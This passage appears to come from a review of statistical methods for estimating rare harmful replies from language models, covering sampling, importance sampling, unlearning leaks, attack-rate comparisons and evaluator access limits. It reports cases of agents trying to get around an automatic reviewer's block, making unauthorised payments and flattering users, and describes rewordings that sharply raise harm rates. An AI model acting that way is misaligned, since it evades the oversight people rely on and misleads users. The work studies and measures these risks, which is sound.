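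Missed harmful replies lower the at-least-one rate less than they lower the average harm rate. If a judge overlooks a fifth of harmful replies, the measured average falls by a fifth, for example from 10% to 8%. But if a prompt has a 10% harm probability and the evaluator draws 50 replies, the at-least-one rate falls only from 99.5% to 98.5%, because the judge would have to miss every harmful reply to change the result. A judge for this kind of test should therefore rarely raise false alarms, even if that means missing some harmful replies. People can also check the flagged replies to each prompt until they find one that is harmful, which takes far less time than reading every reply.

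### The same effect in unlearning

Unlearning means training a model to forget particular information, such as private details or copyrighted text. Researchers usually test it by asking questions about the information and checking whether the replies leak it. This is like a safety test, except that the failure is a leak rather than a harmful reply. The labels are also less open to dispute because the questions have known answers.

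In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They asked it questions about the books and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. With greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. They then sampled 1,024 replies to each question and calculated the highest leak probability compatible with the number of leaks at 99% confidence. This upper bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

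With 1,024 replies, an upper bound above 10% requires roughly 80 leaks or more, so the leak probability for those questions was probably at least about 8%. A question with no leaks would still have a bound above zero, but it would be only 0.45%. At a leak probability of 8%, someone who asked ten times would have a 57% chance of getting the answer. Keyword matching could inflate the leak count somewhat, because a reply may contain the right name by chance.

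They also used three models to draw 1,024 replies to harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and scored the replies for toxicity with a classifier. For the request they show in detail, the average score of the sampled replies was higher than the greedy score in all three models. One request is too few to show that sampling raises the average in general, and the comparisons of greedy and sampled harm rates in the previous section suggest that it often doesn't.

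Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured the at-least-one rate directly. In their main test, they trained a small Llama model on biographies of invented authors, applied several unlearning methods, and asked 400 questions about those authors. They drew 200 replies per question at temperature 1, without excluding low-probability tokens. To check whether each reply contained the answer, they used a language model trained to recognise when one text implies another.

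Drawing 200 replies lets the researchers estimate the rate for any smaller number. If c of the n replies to a question leak, the chance that a random selection of K replies includes at least one leak is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K replies from n. For example, if 2 of 10 replies leak, there are 252 ways to choose five replies, and 56 of them avoid both leaks. The estimate for K = 5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Drawing exactly five replies and checking them would also be right on average, but it would be noisier. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure 25 times for one model, the estimates for K = 128 had a standard deviation of less than 0.7 percentage points.

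The table shows the share of questions with a leak. "Never trained on the authors" is a control model trained without the biographies that the unlearned models were supposed to forget. NPO and BLUR-NPO are two unlearning methods.

| Model | Greedy reply | 1 sampled reply | 8 sampled replies | 128 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
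| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Never trained on the authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

For NPO, the greedy rate and the one-reply rate are nearly equal because sampling adds leaks on some questions and removes them on others. The greedy reply was safe on 81% of the questions, but sampled replies to those questions leaked 10.7% of the time. The greedy reply leaked on the other 19%, where only 62.4% of sampled replies did. The average leak rate for one sampled reply is therefore 20.5%, close to the greedy rate of 19%. With 128 replies, these changes no longer cancel out, because a question that leaks 62.4% of the time still counts as a leak almost every time, and many of the apparently safe questions now count too.

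Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that most current methods give only an illusion of forgetting. The last row of the table weakens that conclusion considerably. A model that was never trained on the biographies still produced the answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 replies, which must be due to guessing or to errors by the scoring model. Many of the questions, such as those about an author's genre, have few plausible answers. NPO's leak rate was 12 percentage points higher than this control's, which is some evidence of remaining knowledge. BLUR-NPO's rate of 55.2% was lower than the control's, so it is no evidence of remaining knowledge.

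The paper also proposes a new method, which kept the rate to 4.1% with 128 replies. But that method repeatedly samples the model's replies, finds leaks with an automatic score and trains the model against them. If the same score also measures success, the model may partly have learned to avoid what that score detects.

The leak rate rises with K only if the replies differ from one another. At temperature 1 with top-p at 0.2, the rate in this test stayed nearly constant as K grew. This strict cut-off often leaves only one possible token, so even 128 replies are nearly identical and give little more information than one.

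### When two scores are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing the success rates of attacks on language models. The first, "conceptual coherence", is that the two scores estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second, "measurement validity", is that each score measures its quantity accurately. Both conditions also apply to harm rates generally. The paper likens breaking the first condition to running a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair however much data the trial collected.

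Comparing a one-reply rate with a K-reply rate fails the first condition in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For the first figure, a request counted as a success if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the second figure was based on a single reply per request. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, a request would have a 98% chance of counting as a success over 392 replies.

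The number of replies can also reverse the ranking of attack methods. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, one method had a success rate of 32% with a single reply per request, and another had 64% with up to 25. When both could produce at most five replies, the first method's rate was 66% and the second's was 16%. The researchers also changed how the second method searched for prompts, so the number of replies doesn't explain the whole reversal.

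A fair comparison between an attack and unmodified requests also requires the same number of replies for each. In a large study, Chu and colleagues gave each attack method about 50 tries but used only one reply to each unmodified request as the baseline. For one Llama 2 model, that baseline was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 replies to each unmodified request at temperature 2, the rate was 83%, close to the 88% that the original study had reported for its best method. The judges were not identical, so the 83% and 88% figures are only roughly comparable. The 83% is also a poor measure of harm because some of the requests were harmless, such as one asking how subscriptions to adult websites work.

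That problem falls under the second condition, as do judge errors. If a judge catches a share TPR of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless ones, the average harm rate it reports is

TPR × q + FPR × (1 − q)

where q is the true average. In an example from the same paper, two systems give harmful replies exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. It still reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if, for instance, it catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones from the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% from the second. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a judge treats two models equally.

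When each prompt gets many replies, much smaller differences in the judge's error rate can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models never give harmful replies, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the first model's replies and 1% of the second's. With one reply per prompt, their scores differ by only 0.9 percentage points. With 100 replies per prompt and independent errors, the chance that at least one reply is flagged is 9.5% for the first model and 63.4% for the second. Using the same K for both models satisfies the first condition but doesn't prevent this.

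A one-reply rate for one model can sometimes be compared with a ten-reply rate for another. If the first model has a one-reply rate of 5%, its ten-reply rate must lie between 5% and 40%, depending on how the harmful replies are spread across prompts. A second model with a ten-reply rate of 60% would then be worse on that measure, provided that both tests used the same prompts and settings and equally accurate judges. If the second model's rate were 30%, either model could be safer.

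Evaluators can avoid this uncertainty by saving the label of every reply. Anyone can then calculate the average harm rate and the at-least-one rate for any K up to the number of replies drawn. Stopping at the first harmful reply saves computation and doesn't change the at-least-one result for the planned K. However, the share of harmful replies among those drawn tends to overstate q. An evaluator who wants both numbers should draw the same number of replies to every prompt.

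## How can rare harmful answers be measured?

If the probability of a harmful reply to a prompt is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100 replies will usually contain none. Harm that rare can still matter in a popular product. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a harmful answer that occurs once in a million replies would occur about 2,500 times a day.

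### Ten thousand replies to each request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much harm a small test can miss. The researchers used one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled replies to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongReject, none of which had adversarial wording. A judge model rated each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a rating of at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

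| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with a harmful reply in 10,000 | False alarm rate that could explain the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 1 in 1,900 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 1 in 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 1 in 9,800 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 1 in 51,000 |

The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the false alarm rate that would produce the sampled result if the model never wrote anything harmful and the judge's errors were independent. Even for the least safe model, false alarms from a judge that correctly classified 99.9% of harmless replies could account for the whole result. The researchers acknowledge that judge models make mistakes but don't estimate how often this one does.

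Comparing the models provides a partial check. If the judge made the same mistakes on every model's refusals, false alarms would affect about as many requests for Olmo-3-7B as for Llama-3.1-8B, and could explain at most about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. However, Llama's refusals may contain more borderline advice, which could lead the judge to make more mistakes on them.

The models' ranking also changed with the number of replies sampled. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied on greedy replies. With small samples, Llama gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen, but with about 1,000 replies per request, it gave them to more. This would happen if Qwen's harmful replies were more frequent but limited to fewer requests.

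### Why ordinary sampling is expensive

Estimating a small probability by counting takes many replies. If the harm probability is q, the share of harmful replies among k draws has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/k). For small q, the standard error as a fraction of q is about 1/√(qk), where qk is the expected number of harmful replies. Reducing this relative error to 30% takes about 11 harmful replies, however rare they are.

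| Harm probability | Chance that 500 replies include a harmful one | Replies needed for a standard error of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 110,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 11 million |

If a model gives a harmful reply with probability 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who draws 500 replies will see no harmful ones 95% of the time and estimate the probability as zero. The rest of the time, at least one reply is harmful, so the estimate is at least 1 in 500, which is 20 times the true value. The estimate is correct only when averaged over many such tests.

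Even with 10,000 replies, if one is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of harm still runs from about 3 in a million to 600 in a million. Drawing 110,000 replies to each of 313 requests would mean generating and judging over 34 million replies per model.

### Importance sampling

Statisticians have long used importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare events from fewer samples. For a language model, this means sampling replies from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighting each reply to correct for the alteration.

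Let P(y | x) be the probability that the original model gives reply y to prompt x, and A(y | x) the probability under the altered model. The judge's label h(y) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The evaluator draws k replies from the altered model and calculates

estimated harm probability = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / A(yᵢ | x)

This weighting gives the right answer on average. The altered model writes reply y to prompt x with probability A(y | x), and each harmful reply counts for P(y | x)/A(y | x), where P is the original model's probability. Multiplying the two gives P(y | x), so the sum over all harmful replies is the probability that the original model writes a harmful reply. This works only if the altered model can write every harmful reply that the original can.

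In this invented example, the original model has only three possible replies to a request and a harm probability of 0.001.

| Reply | Probability, original model | Probability, altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9990 | 0.60 | 1.665 |
| Harmful reply 1 | 0.0006 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Harmful reply 2 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

Suppose ten draws from the altered model give six refusals, three copies of the first harmful reply and one of the second. The refusals add nothing to the sum because their label is 0. The estimate is (3 × 0.002 + 1 × 0.004)/10 = 0.001, which equals the true probability of a harmful reply from the original model. Ten draws from the original model would have a 99% chance of containing no harmful reply.

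Ten draws won't usually work out so neatly, but 500 draws from the altered model would give a standard error of 6% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 draws to match that. A perfect altered model would write only the two harmful replies, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Both weights would then be 0.001, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But to build such a model, the evaluator would already need to know the original model's harmful replies and their relative probabilities.

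Importance sampling requires the probability of each reply under both models. It computes these probabilities as fixed-response scoring does, but for many replies that a model wrote instead of one prepared text. The weights then turn the probabilities into an estimate of the total probability of a harmful reply.

### How much it saves

In *Estimating Tail Risks*, the researchers made altered versions of the five models by adjusting internal signals associated with refusal. They kept each altered model close to the original by blending its next-token probabilities with the original's. They used 10% of the requests to choose how strong the alteration should be, because a weak alteration produces too few harmful replies and a strong one produces replies that the original model would hardly ever write.

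The researchers drew 1,000 replies per request from each altered model and compared the resulting estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary draws. Most estimates agreed well. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

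The agreement is good evidence for probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and above, but weaker evidence for those around 1 in 10,000. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary draws contain one harmful reply on average, so the reference value is itself very uncertain. The researchers also left out requests for which the ordinary draws produced no harmful replies.

Importance sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors either. On average, false alarms add the same amount to the estimate as they would with ordinary sampling. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, a true harm probability of 1 in 10,000 will appear to be about 11 in 10,000. Reducing the sampling error below that level would not remove this bias. In the invented example, one wrongly flagged refusal among 500 draws would add 1.665/500, or 0.0033, to an estimate that should be 0.001.

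### When the altered model misses some of the harm

An altered model that often writes harmful replies can still give a poor estimate if it concentrates on a few kinds of harmful reply and rarely writes others that the original model might give. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

Suppose the altered model in the example gave the second harmful reply a probability of only 0.0001 instead of 0.10. The reply's weight would rise from 0.004 to 4. In 95% of tests with 500 draws, the reply would not appear, and the estimate would be about 0.0006, which is 40% too low. In the other 5%, the reply would add at least 0.008, making the estimate more than eight times the true value. A typical test would show no obvious problem, since it would contain about 150 harmful replies, all with the same weight.

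Long replies make this worse because a reply's weight is the product of one factor per token. If the original model's probability is 5% higher than the altered model's at each of 100 tokens, the reply's weight is about 130, and if it is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.006. Small differences between the models can therefore let one or two replies determine almost the whole estimate.

Yang and colleagues tested their own form of importance sampling on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to make the altered models. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16, which is still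 useful when the estimate would otherwise be zero. However, the models were GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the events were ones that a program could check, such as whether a particular token appeared, which is easier than judging harm.

Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which generates many replies from the original model in parallel, without altering it. The method pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups, copying some replies in sparse groups and dropping some in crowded ones. It then adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same. For example, 100 unfinished replies might each have a weight of 0.01, with 96 heading for a refusal and four that look less certain to refuse. The method could reduce the first group to 50 replies, each with a weight of 0.0192, and copy replies in the second until it also had 50,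 each with a weight of 0.0008. If ten replies from the second group and none from the first ended up harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful reply would be 10 × 0.0008 = 0.008.

They compared this with the method from *Estimating Tail Risks* on Llama-3.1-8B, using three kinds of harmful requests. The table shows the average of five runs of 1,024 samples each.

| Type of request | 10,000 ordinary samples | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
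|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Importance sampling was off by 31%, 44% and 129%, and the weighted ensemble by 14%, 16% and 26%. But five ordinary runs of the same size would have had standard errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so this test doesn't show that either method is worth using at such probabilities. The test may also understate how well importance sampling can work. The model altered for that method gave harmful replies to the disinformation request only 2.34% of the time, slightly less often than the original model. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed only if the altered model gives harmful replies more often than the original, so the alteration was probably too weak.

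The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a tiny story-writing model produced toxic text, then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same samples. At the original threshold, the importance sampling estimate was off by 3%. At the lowest threshold, toxic text was nearly seven times as common and the estimate was 58% too low. The best versions of the weighted ensemble stayed within 4% at every threshold. An altered model tuned for one definition of harm may rarely write the replies that only a broader definition counts as harmful, so importance samples are risky to reuse if the evaluator expects to update the judge.

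### How rewording changes the probability

*Estimating Tail Risks* covers many more prompts because its estimates need less computation. It used xAI's Grok-3 to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each. Grok-3 was told only to paraphrase, not to try to get past a refusal. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility towards foreigners, the worst rewording raised the estimate from about 1 in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from 1 in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

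Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, because some estimates are high by luck. The researchers therefore drew 100 new ordinary replies to each of 100 requests and to each request's worst rewording. The table shows how many of these prompts received at least one harmful reply.

| Model | Original wording | Worst rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
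| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is therefore real, though its exact size is uncertain for the rarest cases. Some published estimates for the original wordings are extremely small, including one of 5 in a trillion. A test with 10,000 ordinary replies could not confirm such a figure, and under-coverage tends to make estimates too low.

Some rewordings may also have changed what the user asked for. In one original request, the user says that disputing a card payment is the only way to trick a shop into a refund. The reworded version leaves out the trickery and asks for help to proceed legally. A model that is more willing to answer the reworded version isn't necessarily inconsistent.

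These shifts are much larger than the few percentage points that usually separate greedy decoding from a single sample. They also mean that even a precise estimate of a 1 in a million harm probability for one wording of a prompt doesn't rule out a probability of 1 in 5 for another wording that a user might just as easily type.

An evaluator can instead measure many prompts and look at how the probabilities are distributed. If a share F of prompts have a harm probability below some threshold, the same reasoning as for repeated replies gives the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it:

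1 − Fⁿ

The researchers used 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But if they split the prompts at random, as their description suggests, most requests had rewordings in both parts. Predicting the results for new requests would be harder.

### Forecasting beyond the test

The formula only works for thresholds that some of the tested prompts exceed. If the highest harm probability among 1,000 prompts is 1%, F is 1 for any higher threshold, and the formula gives a zero chance of a worse prompt, however many arrive. To forecast the highest harm probability among a million prompts, an evaluator has to make an assumption about the distribution above the highest value in the test.

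Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, mostly researchers at Anthropic, do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations. They start with what they call a prompt's elicitation probability, which for harmful behaviour is the per-prompt harm probability. They then convert each probability p into a score:

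ψ = −log(−log p)

For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at high scores. The researchers fit a line through the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose a test finds that 1 in 100 prompts has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Making the prompts ten times as rare has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. The straight line means the same factor applies at each further tenfold step. The exponent is then 2.67 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for 1 in 100,000, which give probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A company that expects 100,000 such prompts should therefore expect the worst one to produce the behaviour in about 1 in 60 replies, even though the worst prompt in a test of 1,000 would do so in only about 1 in 10,000.

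To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured elicitation in three different ways:

| What they measured | How they obtained it |
|---|---|
| Probability of one exact sentence containing key information | One pass through the network |
| Probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it | One pass through the network |
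| Share of sampled replies that contain the key word anywhere | Repeated sampling |

Most of the experiments used the first two measures because they take little computation. Neither measures the probability of a harmful answer. The first covers only one wording, like any fixed-response score. The second gives the chance of the key word after the model has written the start of the sentence, which it might almost never do on its own. The third is closest to what a user would see, although it also counts replies that mention the key word in a warning.

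The method's forecasts of the highest probability among the prompts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

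A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the highest probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. In a safety test, an underestimate is usually more dangerous than an overestimate because it could lead a company to release a model it should have fixed first.

The much smaller test with repeated sampling used one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 10,000 prompts and usually 100 replies to each. It covered only substances for which no prompt in an initial set of 100 had reached 50%. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. This is far lower than the error for exact sentences, but the probabilities were also much higher, which leaves less room for an error of several orders of magnitude. In three quarters of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted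 whether any prompt would exceed 50%.

The forecasts also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. Real users may change their wording after a refusal, and the Grok-3 experiment suggests that even an innocent rewording can matter a lot. The researchers checked forecasts for up to 500,000 prompts, about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They think the method would extend to billions, but nobody has tested whether the straight line holds that far. The line is also fitted to only ten scores, so a single unusual prompt can noticeably change the forecast.

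Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to reduce the computation that repeated sampling requires. The two methods work well together because importance sampling can estimate the harm probability of each tested prompt, and the extreme value method can then extrapolate from those estimates to more prompts. An evaluator who combined them would not have to rely on the probability of one exact sentence, but errors in the estimates for the highest-scoring prompts would carry over into the forecast.

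### Rare inputs are a different question

Some research on rare outputs measures randomness in the prompts rather than in the replies. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study models that use greedy decoding, so the only question is which prompts lead to a particular token. They estimate

P(the most probable next token is t), for a prompt drawn at random

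In their work, an estimate of 1 in a million means that 1 random prompt in a million leads to the token every time. In *Estimating Tail Risks*, the same estimate means that 1 reply in a million to a particular prompt is harmful. A model could do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two and four layers, tiny by current standards, on random strings of tokens such as jumbled English words or pieces of code. They used about 4.3 billion random prompts to measure the probabilities of the target tokens, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

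Importance sampling over prompts searches for inputs that lead to the target token and weights them as before. A second method splits each of the model's internal states into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, which the software can check for the target token without having to find an input that produces it. In tests, both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best overall.

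Parulekar and Liu (2026) show in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this ranking depends on how the evaluator scores errors. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over prompts often found no instances and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment required the true probabilities, which an evaluator wouldn't have in practice. The recombination method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, probably because the two parts of a state aren't really independent. Parulekar and Liu's new method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token.

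The new method usually performed best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. Recombination tended to overestimate, so it performed best when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. Any test for rare harm involves the same choice about how heavily to penalise each kind of error. A developer looking for reasons not to release a model may prefer an estimate that is usually too high, while one deciding which of many problems to fix first needs estimates with little bias.

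### Access and model size

Importance sampling with an altered model requires the original model's weights (the numbers set during training), so only the developer can use it on a closed commercial model. The best versions of the weighted ensemble also use the model's internal signals. The exact-sentence forecasts need only the model's probabilities, but outside evaluators often can't get those either.

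*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that needs access only to a model's replies. It treats a rare event as the last in a series of increasingly severe events and estimates the chance of reaching each level from the one before. If that chance is 10% at each of six levels, the final event has a probability of 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million, but each step only requires estimating a 1-in-10 chance. The method samples prompts and replies together, so it estimates the probability across a whole set of possible prompts, not for a single prompt. It also needs a judge that can rank harmless replies by how close they come to being harmful, which is harder than labelling the harmful ones.

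The published tests of importance sampling for harmful replies used open-weight models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, which answered single messages without reasoning first. Larger models may be less likely to give harmful replies, which would make ordinary sampling even less practical and importance-sampling estimates harder to check. A developer could first compare the two methods on requests for which harmful replies are common enough to count, and use importance sampling for rarer harm only if the results agree.

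## Which scoring methods suit deployed models that reason, use tools or hide their probabilities?

Most of the evidence so far comes from open-weight models that answered a single message without reasoning first. The products people use often work differently. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes a long internal chain of thought before it replies, can run code and use websites, and is deployed with filters that block some harmful exchanges.

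A safety test is more realistic the more closely its prompt format, temperature, reasoning, tools and filters match those of the deployed model. Temperature mattered a good deal for the PreSafe models described earlier, and standing instructions can matter just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes simulated office tasks that invite mistakes such as unauthorised payments. Without the default policy that tells the model when to ask for approval, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such mistakes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, which reduced Sol's error rate from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

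However, OpenAI deliberately runs many of its tests without the production filters to learn how the model itself behaves. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, switched off a model's cyber filters in one test for a similar reason. If a model produced harmful replies 2% of the time and a filter stopped 95% of them, the product would deliver harmful replies only 0.1% of the time. Both rates are useful, but only the second describes what users would receive.

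### When the model reasons first

In a reasoning model, an evaluator has to read first-token probabilities at the start of the visible reply instead of right after the prompt, as Weng and colleagues did. The score then depends on which reasoning the software happened to draw. The overall chance of a refusal is the sum over all possible reasoning that led Miller to limit the method to questions answered without a chain of thought. To estimate it for a prompt x, the evaluator draws K pieces of reasoning, r₁ to r_K, and averages the results:

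estimate = (1/K) × Σ P(refusal | x, rₖ)

Suppose a model's reasoning about an ambiguous request can go only two ways. With probability 0.8 it concludes that the request is dangerous, and the model then refuses with probability 0.99. With probability 0.2 it concludes that the user has a legitimate purpose, and the model then refuses with probability 0.05. The overall probability of a refusal is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.802. An evaluator who samples one piece of reasoning and reads the refusal probability after it will get 0.99 or 0.05, both far from 0.802.

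Averaging over several draws fixes this, but the probabilities then offer little advantage over judging the replies. With ten draws, the average of the probabilities has a standard error of 11.9 percentage points, and the share of refusals among ten judged replies has one of 12.6. The two are close because nearly all the variation comes from which way the reasoning goes. Reading probabilities would help much more if the reasoning left the decision open. If the two refusal probabilities were 0.82 and 0.73, the overall chance of refusal would still be 0.802, but the standard error of the averaged probabilities would drop to 1.1 points.

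Switching the reasoning off would let evaluators score the same position as before, but they would be testing a different configuration from the one deployed. OpenAI found that Astra can do far more without reasoning than earlier models could, but the company has no plans to offer that setting to users.

### When the model uses tools

A model that carries out a task over many steps with tools is usually called an agent. Its behaviour depends on what the tools return as well as on what it writes, so the sum has to cover every possible sequence of actions and results. The model's next-token distribution doesn't give the probability that a website is down or that a password works, so even a developer with full access would have to run the agent, or simulate its surroundings, to find out.

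The runs can also be extremely long. In AISI's Zero Energy test, agents try to take over a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens. Evaluators can predict almost nothing about how such a run will end from its first token, and no text written in advance could substitute for the run.

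Evaluators can save effort by starting test runs close to the decision they want to study. In one of OpenAI's tests, each run begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked one of the agent's commands. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In a similar test with warnings and access errors, the rates were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. These rates describe behaviour only after an agent meets a barrier, so to estimate how often the problem would occur in use, an evaluator would also need to know how often agents meet such barriers.

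### What outside evaluators can still read or set

OpenAI mostly withholds token probabilities when its models are reasoning. Its documentation page *Create chat completion* warns that the supported settings differ between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that log-probabilities have been missing from reasoning models since o1-preview, released in 2024. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message that says reasoning models don't support them, although GPT-5.1 did return some.

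GPT-5.1 can run with reasoning off, which probably explains the exception. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI accepts requests for log-probabilities or a particular temperature only when reasoning is off. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in TrustList's software directory, that newer model rejects requests to turn reasoning off. If the entry is right and OpenAI still applies the same rule, outside evaluators can neither read GPT-6.2 Astra's probabilities nor set its temperature. Users in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* report that two earlier, smaller models, GPT-5 mini and nano, accept only a temperature of 1.

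Anthropic has also restricted users' control over sampling. In October 2025, it still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p, but not both. Companies that resell or connect to Anthropic's models describe tighter limits since then. OpenRouter lists temperature, top-p and top-k as removed in Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* does the same for Sonnet 5. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* adds that Claude Opus 5 doesn't let users prefill the beginning of a reply either. Access to probabilities was already a problem with Claude 3.5, which *MORABLES* had to leave out of its letter scoring.

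The evidence on Google is limited and older. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a reply confirmed that the interface did not yet support them. That interface imitates OpenAI's, so the thread doesn't show whether Google's own interface provides log-probabilities for its 2026 models.

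According to OpenRouter's guides, the removed settings "will be ignored". An evaluator who requests temperature 0 may therefore receive ordinary sampled replies, with no error message, and publish them as greedy results. A quick check is to send the same prompt 20 times. Replies at temperature 0 can still diverge, as the Feynman test showed, but they shouldn't start in several different ways unless the top tokens are nearly tied.

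For a model with all these restrictions, an outside evaluator can't use first-token scoring, fixed-response scoring, greedy decoding or importance sampling. The evaluator can only sample replies at the provider's settings and judge them. This loses little realism, since other customers get the same settings. But the evaluator can't compare two companies' models under the same decoding settings, or tell whether a changed score comes from a new model or a new default. Open-weight models have none of these restrictions, so research on probability scoring will probably continue to rely on them.

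### How many runs evaluators draw

OpenAI's system card shows how the developer and its outside testers sample answers. The table includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests whether instructions hidden in web pages and files can hijack an agent, and from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

| Test | Runs | What the number is | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
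| Replayed coding tasks (OpenAI) | 1 per task, 54,218 tasks | Share with a severe flag | 0.063% | 0.135% |
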